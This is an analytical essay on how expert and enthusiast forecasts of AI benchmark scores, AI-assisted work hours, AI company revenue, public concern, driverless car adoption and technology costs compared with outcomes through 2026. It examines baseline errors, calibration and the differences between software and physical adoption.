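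LEAP's forecasts were much too low. Its median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, but Todd reports 94% by September 2026. The organizers may still have to check that figure against the version of the problems they specified, but a revision is unlikely to erase a 19-point gap with four years left.

The median expert forecast that AI would score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score within weeks of the survey closing on December 20, 2025. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

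Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The two figures may be closer than they seem, because the test was very small. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's article says that the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would be eight out of 15. When LEAP asked the question, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two. The reader also points out that those four models had together solved three different problems, which makes solving five look like a smaller step.

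Luck can affect the score because there are only 15 problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would have about a 5% chance of solving five or more. The question also counts only the best score by any model, and the problems change over time, so there are many chances for a lucky result, while unlucky results are ignored. Respondents should have allowed for this, so it doesn't excuse their forecast, but it means that the score exaggerates how much the models had improved.

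The time-horizon forecast is still unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median will be right only if the best horizon grows by no more than about 10% over the rest of the year, although it had recently been doubling every few months. Todd predicted six hours and thinks that is on track. METR has difficulty measuring the newest models, which could make the final answer hard to establish.

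### Why the enthusiasts came closer

The AI Digest respondents forecast only one year ahead, which was easier than forecasting 2030. But a short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy, since LEAP's experts also had about a year for LiveCodeBench Pro and were wrong almost immediately.

A clear trend helps forecasters more. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench already had scores well above zero, so respondents could see how fast those scores were rising. On LiveCodeBench Pro, each model had solved only one problem, so they had little to extrapolate from. Todd thinks he misjudged cases like this because he didn't fully recognize that progress is often steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds two points a year to a score of 2% will quickly fall behind. Todd also put his early forecasts halfway between the faster trend since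 2024 and the slower one before it, but the faster trend continued.

The choice of respondents also seems to matter. In 2025, Todd told LEAP that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The AI Digest respondents had earlier predicted 40% for the end of 2025, so neither the time span nor newer information can explain why LEAP's forecasts were lower. Part of the difference could come from the starting figure, since the AI Digest form eventually showed OpenAI's own score of about 24% for o3, while Epoch AI's later test of the model found a best score of 18.7%. The rest probably reflects the AI Digest enthusiasts' stronger belief in rapid progress.

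Greater enthusiasm doesn't always produce better forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but weren't more accurate. In early 2025, the 15 people who had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) gave a median of 65.7%. The actual score was 40.7%, well below even their 25th percentile of 52%. Todd also cites an estimate that AI has moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a group of forecasters' 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey may have been about as optimistic as was warranted for that particular year.

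Some LEAP panellists now expect AI to have a larger impact than they did in their first survey. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters' larger rise fits the tournament results, in which they had underestimated AI by more than the experts had.

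### Wrong medians and honest ranges

Forecasters whose median is wrong may still have judged their uncertainty well. Respondents to the AI Digest survey could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, 70% of these ranges contained the actual score. On the other four benchmarks, between 76.5% and 87% did. The average across all five was 81%, almost exactly the intended 80%.

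That is encouraging, but fewer than 40% of respondents to each question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld check may also predate a correction to the final score. Above all, there were only five benchmarks, and their scores tend to rise together.

The choice of benchmarks can also make forecasters look too pessimistic. Survey writers like tests on which AI still does badly, because a test on which AI already scores near the maximum leaves little to forecast. When scores start low, a forecast has far more room to be too low than too high. For example, the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro was about 7% at the time of the LEAP survey. Since a best score can't fall, a forecast of 14% could have been at most about seven points too high but as much as 86 points too low.

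Recent surveys also took most of their scored questions from mathematics, programming and other computer work, where AI has improved fastest. The 2016 list included folding laundry, assembling Lego and running a five-kilometre race, none of which AI had managed by Levermore's deadline. If the 2022 tournament had asked about tasks like these, its forecasters might have looked too optimistic about some kinds of AI and too pessimistic about others.

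## How forecasts of adoption, revenue and cost have turned out

Only a few expert forecasts of AI adoption have reached their deadlines. Forecasters in 2025 predicted about half the revenue that AI companies earned. An earlier group expected driverless cars to be thousands of times more common than they are. The table gives the main cases.

| What people forecast | Who forecast it | Deadline | Forecast | Outcome |
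|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | LEAP experts, 2025 | End of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% or a little more |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | LEAP superforecasters | End of 2026 | $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |
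| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% |
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | The firms themselves, early 2025 | Mid-2025 | 9% | About 9% |
| Driverless share of cars on US roads | World Economic Forum respondents, 2015 | 2025 | 78% of respondents expected at least 10% | Under 0.01% |

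### Assisted work hours

The median expert in LEAP predicted that people would use generative AI in 4% of US work hours at the end of 2025. The median forecast for 2027 was 8%, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that quotes LEAP's results. The end of 2025 has passed, but it is hard to say whether the 4% forecast was too low.

The problem starts with the 2% baseline that respondents saw, which came from the first version of the St. Louis Fed's study, based on an August 2024 survey. According to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, that version put the share between 0.5% and 3.5%, and 2% is the midpoint. The economists then raised their estimate several times. The February revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2025) gave 1% to 5%, and a later version gave 1.6% to 6.6%, the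 source of the 4.1% figure for November 2024. Some of the increase could be real growth between August and November, but the share is unlikely to have doubled in three months when it grew by only about half over the next eighteen.

Respondents also saw two starting points that didn't match. Murphy and colleagues told them that a June 2025 version of the study estimated a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, then described the 2.0% baseline as the average of that range, which is actually 3.35%. A respondent who forecast 4% may have expected the share to double, or to grow by only a fifth.

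The economists, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, have repeated their survey every quarter since 2024. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that the assisted share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. Todd gives 5.7% for the end of 2025, but that figure seems slightly out of date, because AI CERTs, a training company, dates it to August 2025. If the share kept rising, it was probably about 6% by December.

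The forecast of 4% was too low. However, any respondents who started from 2% expected the share to double in little more than a year, and on the revised series it grew by a factor of only about 1.4 between November 2024 and August 2025. They would have underestimated the level but overestimated the growth. We can apply each change that respondents might have had in mind to the revised baseline of 4.1%.

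| Expected change | Forecast if respondents had seen 4.1% |
|---|---|
| The share doubles, as from 2% to 4% | 8.2% |
| The share rises by two percentage points | 6.1% |
| The share rises by a fifth, as from 3.35% to 4% | 4.9% |

The first of these forecasts would have been too high, the second almost exact, and the third too low. The medians don't show which change the experts had in mind, and different experts probably reasoned differently.

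This miss is also weak evidence of how well experts foresee change. Respondents answered only a few months before the deadline, when the share was probably already close to 5.7%. Most of their error was therefore in estimating the current share, and many of them made it because the organizers gave them the same outdated figure. Counting it as hundreds of failed forecasts would make the panel look badly calibrated for a reason that has little to do with its judgement. The organizers can still use the question to rank respondents, since everyone saw the same background, but they should exclude it from calibration assessments or report the results with and without it.

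The measurement is also imprecise. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming use the midpoint between lower and upper bounds based on workers' reports of their own use. For November 2024 the bounds were five percentage points apart, about three times the experts' error. LEAP's rules also use the midpoint, so another change in how the economists calculate the bounds could change which forecasts look accurate.

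The experts' forecast of 8% for the end of 2027 looks reasonable so far. The share rose by 1.6 points in the nine months to August 2025 but by only 0.6 in the next nine. By the end of 2027, it would reach about 7.6% if it keeps growing at the slower pace, or 8.6% if it grows at the average pace of the full 18 months. Todd's forecast of 12% would require much faster growth.

The forecast of 18% for 2030 is harder to judge. The share would reach only 10% to 13% if it rose by the same number of percentage points each year, but about 23% if it kept growing by a third each year, as it did on average between late 2024 and the spring of 2026. Much of the recent growth came from new users, though, and the number of workers who can still start is limited. The FRED Blog reports that the proportion of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, which alone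 would have raised assisted hours by 39%. Assisted hours actually rose by 54%, and the rest of the increase came from users relying on AI for more of their time.

### Revenue

AI Digest asked respondents to forecast the combined *annualized revenue* of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. As Epoch AI points out, these respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, yet they still underestimated revenue by nearly half.

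An outdated baseline was part of the problem here too. The survey form gave the current total as $4.7 billion, but this included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

How much this mattered depends on how respondents interpreted the $4.7 billion baseline. If they took it as the total at the end of 2024, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold in a year, and would have forecast about $22 billion from the correct baseline of $6.4 billion. But some may have noticed that most of the figure was four months old. Their forecast then implied 3.4-fold growth over sixteen months, which is equivalent to 2.5-fold over twelve. Applying that rate to $6.4 billion gives the same $16 billion, so the correct baseline wouldn't have changed their forecast. Either forecast would have been far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

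Respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with the total for the year. Epoch AI found that nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, while the other 22 were too vague to tell. It doubts that this confusion explains much of the error. However, if annualized revenue grew at a constant rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the companies would have earned about $15 billion in 2025, so a forecast of $16 billion would have been close if the question had been about the year's total.

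Two small groups answered the same question on Metaculus. The seven people who answered *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) gave a median of $15.7 billion, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. The nine who answered Metaculus' 2025 copy of the question gave a higher median of $18.2 billion and a narrower range of $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. The result was above both ranges, though only just above the first. By the quantile loss that LEAP uses, the two forecasts were almost equally good, at 13.2 and 13.4, because the first group's wider range made up for its worse median.

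People inside the companies seem to have underestimated revenue too. In mid-2025, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $4 billion and that the company should easily beat its main projection for the year. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2-fold in 2026, and Anthropic for fourfold or less.

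Anthropic and OpenAI both grew quickly in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's rose from about $21 billion to over $40 billion by August, with four months of the year left. Company budgets aren't quite forecasts, since managers may prefer to promise investors too little rather than too much. Still, the companies appear to have underestimated their revenue despite having better access to private information.

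LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion at the end of 2026. According to You and Bye, it had reached $105 billion by August. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, underestimated revenue. Todd notes that the scenario's leading AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

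Todd's own median for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high. Revenue would have to double in about four and a half months after July to reach it. The last two doublings took about three months and then around four, according to estimates by You and Bye, so his forecast is possible but leaves little room for growth to slow.

Simple extrapolation did better than many people's intuition. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* noted that extending the trend would put Anthropic at $100 billion and OpenAI at only $60 billion by the end of 2026, but found it hard to imagine Anthropic getting so far ahead with less computing power. By August, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by a wide margin.

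The two companies' revenue figures are not entirely comparable, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through other companies' cloud platforms differently. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If a customer spends $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $80. A customer who switched from OpenAI to Anthropic would therefore raise their combined revenue by $20 without spending any more. Such differences are too small to explain a sevenfold increase, but they could determine whether a close forecast was right.

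You and Bye suggest that revenue accelerated in 2026 because coding agents became good enough for many more customers around the end of 2025. ChatGPT's launch had a similar effect in 2023, after which growth slowed. If each large improvement in AI attracts a new set of customers, a forecast based only on how quickly existing products spread will miss these jumps. Forecasters also have to predict when the next improvement will come and how many people will pay for it.

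In 2025 the three companies' revenue grew almost fivefold, while the share of US work hours assisted by AI grew by about half. An expert could therefore have forecast one well and the other very badly.

### Public concern

The AI Digest respondents, however, overestimated the percentage of Americans who would name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% the year before.

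Epoch AI suspects that many respondents chose a small round number. A few gave forecasts above 5%, and some of these respondents expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention than they did. Respondents may also have overestimated how much everyone else thinks about AI because they think about it a lot themselves and know others who do.

Small differences in this figure mean little, since in a poll of 1,000 people, 0.4% is four people and 0.6% is six. The forecast missed by enough that this doesn't matter, but we can't conclude much from the apparent rise in concern.

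The question also sets a very high standard, because each person has to put technology ahead of the economy, immigration, health care and everything else, and someone very worried about AI could still name inflation. The forecast therefore tested whether respondents knew how technology ranks among the public's worries, rather than how many people are worried. The AI Futures Project has since invited people to forecast public opinion and revenue again in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which will show whether respondents adjust.

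### Driverless cars and audits by 2025

Ten years earlier, forecasters had been much too optimistic about some kinds of adoption. For its 2015 report *Deep Shift*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 800 executives and experts, mostly from information technology, when society would reach 21 "tipping points". It reported the percentage who expected each by 2025.

About 78% of respondents expected driverless cars to make up at least 10% of all cars on US roads by then. Americans own more than 280 million vehicles, so 10% would have been about 28 million. Waymo doesn't disclose its exact fleet size, but even 10,000 driverless cars would have been 0.004% of US vehicles.

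A smaller majority, about 67%, expected people around the world to make more journeys in shared cars than in private ones. This was also far from happening. For both forecasts to come true, people would have had to replace or give up many cars within ten years. Many drivers keep a car for longer than that, so even if a perfect driverless car had gone on sale in 2020, driverless cars might not have made up 10% of the total by 2025.

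The respondents' forecast for AI in accounting is harder to judge. About 75% expected AI to perform 30% of corporate audits by 2025. Auditors do use AI for tasks such as looking for unusual transactions, but they still take responsibility for the results. If "perform" means doing the whole audit, the forecast was wrong. If it means doing a substantial part of the work, checking the forecast would require defining "substantial" and counting the audits that qualify.

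These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 78% of respondents expected the tipping point by 2025, each of them may have thought it only slightly more likely than not. If everyone saw a 55% chance, the figure could be 100%. So we can't score the survey as if it had given a 78% probability. But most respondents were wrong about driverless cars, and the actual number was so far below the threshold that bad luck or a slightly late launch can't explain it.

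Repeated surveys show that the expected dates for self-driving vehicles have moved back. In *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, published in January 2024, the consultancy McKinsey reported that industry leaders' timelines had slipped by two to three years since its 2021 survey, which left the expected dates about as far away as before. Respondents now expected robotaxis to be available on a large scale by 2030.

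LEAP's forecasts for driverless taxis look more realistic so far. If Waymo was giving about four million rides a month in the autumn of 2026, which is uncertain, driverless cars had around 1% of the US ride-hailing market. That share would have to double every year to reach the median expert's forecast of 20% by the end of 2030, and grow by a little over 60% a year to reach the superforecasters' 8%. On that estimate, Waymo's daily rides have grown about 2.5-fold a year since April 2025, so the experts' forecast is still achievable. That pace will be harder to maintain when each doubling requires tens of thousands of extra cars rather than a few thousand.

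### What firms expect of themselves

Firms have been fairly good at predicting whether they will soon use AI. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of US firms planned to use it within six months, which was close to the share actually using it at the end of June. Managers may have already chosen a supplier or set aside money, so they are partly reporting decisions they have made.

This agreement shows only that the total was right; individual firms may still have predicted their own behaviour incorrectly. Suppose 9 of 100 firms plan to use AI. If three of them change their minds and three others start unexpectedly, the final figure is still 9%, although six firms were wrong. The Census Bureau could check individual predictions by comparing the answers of firms that responded both times.

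Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at almost 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

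These forecasts are at least consistent with one another. Yotzov and colleagues define productivity as sales per employee, so a firm that sells 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer staff should become about 1.5% more productive, close to the 1.4% that executives expected. American executives were more optimistic and expected a gain of 2.25%.

The executives could still be right despite the lack of effects so far. A firm may need a few years to connect AI to its own data, train staff and change who does what. A few firms could also account for most of the benefit. If AI made one firm in ten 10% more productive and did nothing for the others, the average gain would be 1%, even though nine in ten executives would truthfully report no effect.

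There is still reason to be cautious, because the executives expected large effects to begin just after a period in which most had noticed none. People can easily keep expecting a new technology's benefits within the next three years. We don't know what the same executives would have forecast in 2022, so we would need to repeat the survey in early 2029 to see whether they have this habit.

The executives expected adoption to change much less than AI's effects. They forecast that 75% of firms would use AI within three years, only six percentage points more than already did. If that forecast is right, most of the extra productivity would have to come from firms that already have AI and learn to use it better.

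American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives across the four countries expected AI to reduce it. Executives know more about their firms' hiring plans, and some employees may not want to imagine losing their jobs. However, executives may know less about how staff use AI.

### Cost forecasts

A revenue forecast doesn't test whether people can forecast costs, because revenue depends on price and how much customers buy. If the price of a token falls by half and customers use ten times as many, revenue rises fivefold. An expert who misjudged both changes could still get the revenue right if the two errors cancelled out.

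The 2022 tournament included a question outside AI about the cost of hydrogen. Superforecasters and experts both forecast a much lower cost than the actual one.

A larger test, on other energy technologies, found the opposite. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical models for six technologies for which they had both expert forecasts and actual costs. The models estimated each technology's 2019 cost using only data from before each forecast's starting year.

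Some of the models used *Moore's law*, under which cost falls by the same percentage each year. Others used *Wright's law*, under which cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. For example, if each doubling cuts cost by 20%, an eightfold increase in total production (three doublings) reduces cost to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original level.

Overall, the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often. But nearly all the technologies became cheaper than either the models or the experts had forecast. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because of changes across the whole energy sector, such as new government policies.

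Some of this probably applies to AI. Experts may be overconfident about costs in any field, and a simple trend is a useful check on their forecasts. AI forecasters have made some of the same mistakes, such as expecting AI revenue growth to slow when it didn't.

Under Wright's law, errors in forecasting adoption would also lead to errors in forecasting cost. Suppose a forecaster expects the use of AI to grow eightfold, but it grows 64-fold. With the same 20% reduction per doubling, she would forecast a cost of 51% of today's, when the true figure would be 0.8⁶, or 26%. Even if she knew exactly how use affects cost, her forecast would be about twice the true cost.

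However, AI costs are harder to define than energy costs. A watt of solar capacity is much the same product as it was twenty years ago, whereas this year's AI model can do things that last year's couldn't. A forecaster can keep quality constant by asking for the price of reaching a certain benchmark score, but companies may lose interest in a benchmark once most models do well on it. AI companies also set prices to attract customers or make a profit, so a price cut doesn't always mean that the model has become cheaper to run. There are also only a few years of prices to extrapolate from. The energy results are a good reason to compare experts with simple models of AI costs, but they don't show which would be more accurate.

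### Do the errors share a direction?

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and AI-assisted work hours, but overestimated the use of driverless cars and public concern about AI. This may be because they are too cautious about uses that spread through software and too optimistic about uses that need new equipment, permits or ways of working. A firm can start paying for a better model on the day it comes out, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy cars, find somewhere to keep them and get permission to operate in each city.

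This fits most of the results in the table, but there are other explanations. The driverless car forecasts looked ten years ahead from 2015, while most of the software forecasts looked about a year ahead from 2025. Perhaps technology experts were too optimistic in 2015 and too cautious in 2025, whatever they were forecasting. Or perhaps people generally expect too much over ten years and too little over one. With so few results, we can't tell these explanations apart.

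None of the 21 tipping points in the 2015 survey was about office workers using a general-purpose chatbot, because hardly anyone had thought of it. The results therefore can't show how badly respondents would have underestimated the most widely used kind of AI in 2025. Any list of questions about distant adoption is likely to leave out some of the uses that will matter most, which makes forecasters look more optimistic than they are.

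Some software forecasts are also exceptions. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, forecast in 2025 that within a year AI agents would complete more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and spending on advertising aimed at such agents would reach $5 billion. It marked this as a miss. Retailers didn't need new vehicles or factories, but shoppers had to trust an agent with their money, and changing people's habits can take as long as building equipment.

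Physical uses of AI can also grow quickly. If the estimate of four million rides a month is right, Waymo's rides grew about 3.7-fold between April 2025 and September 2026, while the share of work hours assisted by AI grew 1.5-fold in a similar period. Driverless taxis are still rare because they started from such a small share. This is partly why a forecaster can be right about growth but wrong about the level of adoption.

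Buying software is also easier than benefiting from it. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI is becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The executives' reports that AI has had little effect on their firms support him. So does Todd's observation that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. That forecast was easy to get right, though, because large effects on a whole economy within a year or two would be unusual for any technology. Epoch AI considers revenue a possible counterexample to Patel's view, because customers wouldn't keep spending so much more on something that was no more useful, but some of them may be paying for benefits they expect later.

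LEAP's forecasts for driverless trips and assisted work hours will provide a better test at the end of 2027, when both can be checked. The same experts made these forecasts within a few months of each other, so differences in date or in who answered won't explain much of any difference in their accuracy. If the experts were too low on work hours and too high on driverless trips, the distinction between software and physical uses will look more convincing. If they were too low on both, they probably underestimated AI adoption in general.

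Researchers will also be able to study the total for work hours task by task. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* describes new questions in the survey behind the St. Louis Fed's figures. Workers see the ten most important tasks in their occupation, say which ones they do, and report which of those AI regularly helps them with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026. If a forecast of total hours turns out to be right, researchers could use data like these to check whether the experts understood which tasks people would use AI for or whether their errors on different tasks cancelled out.
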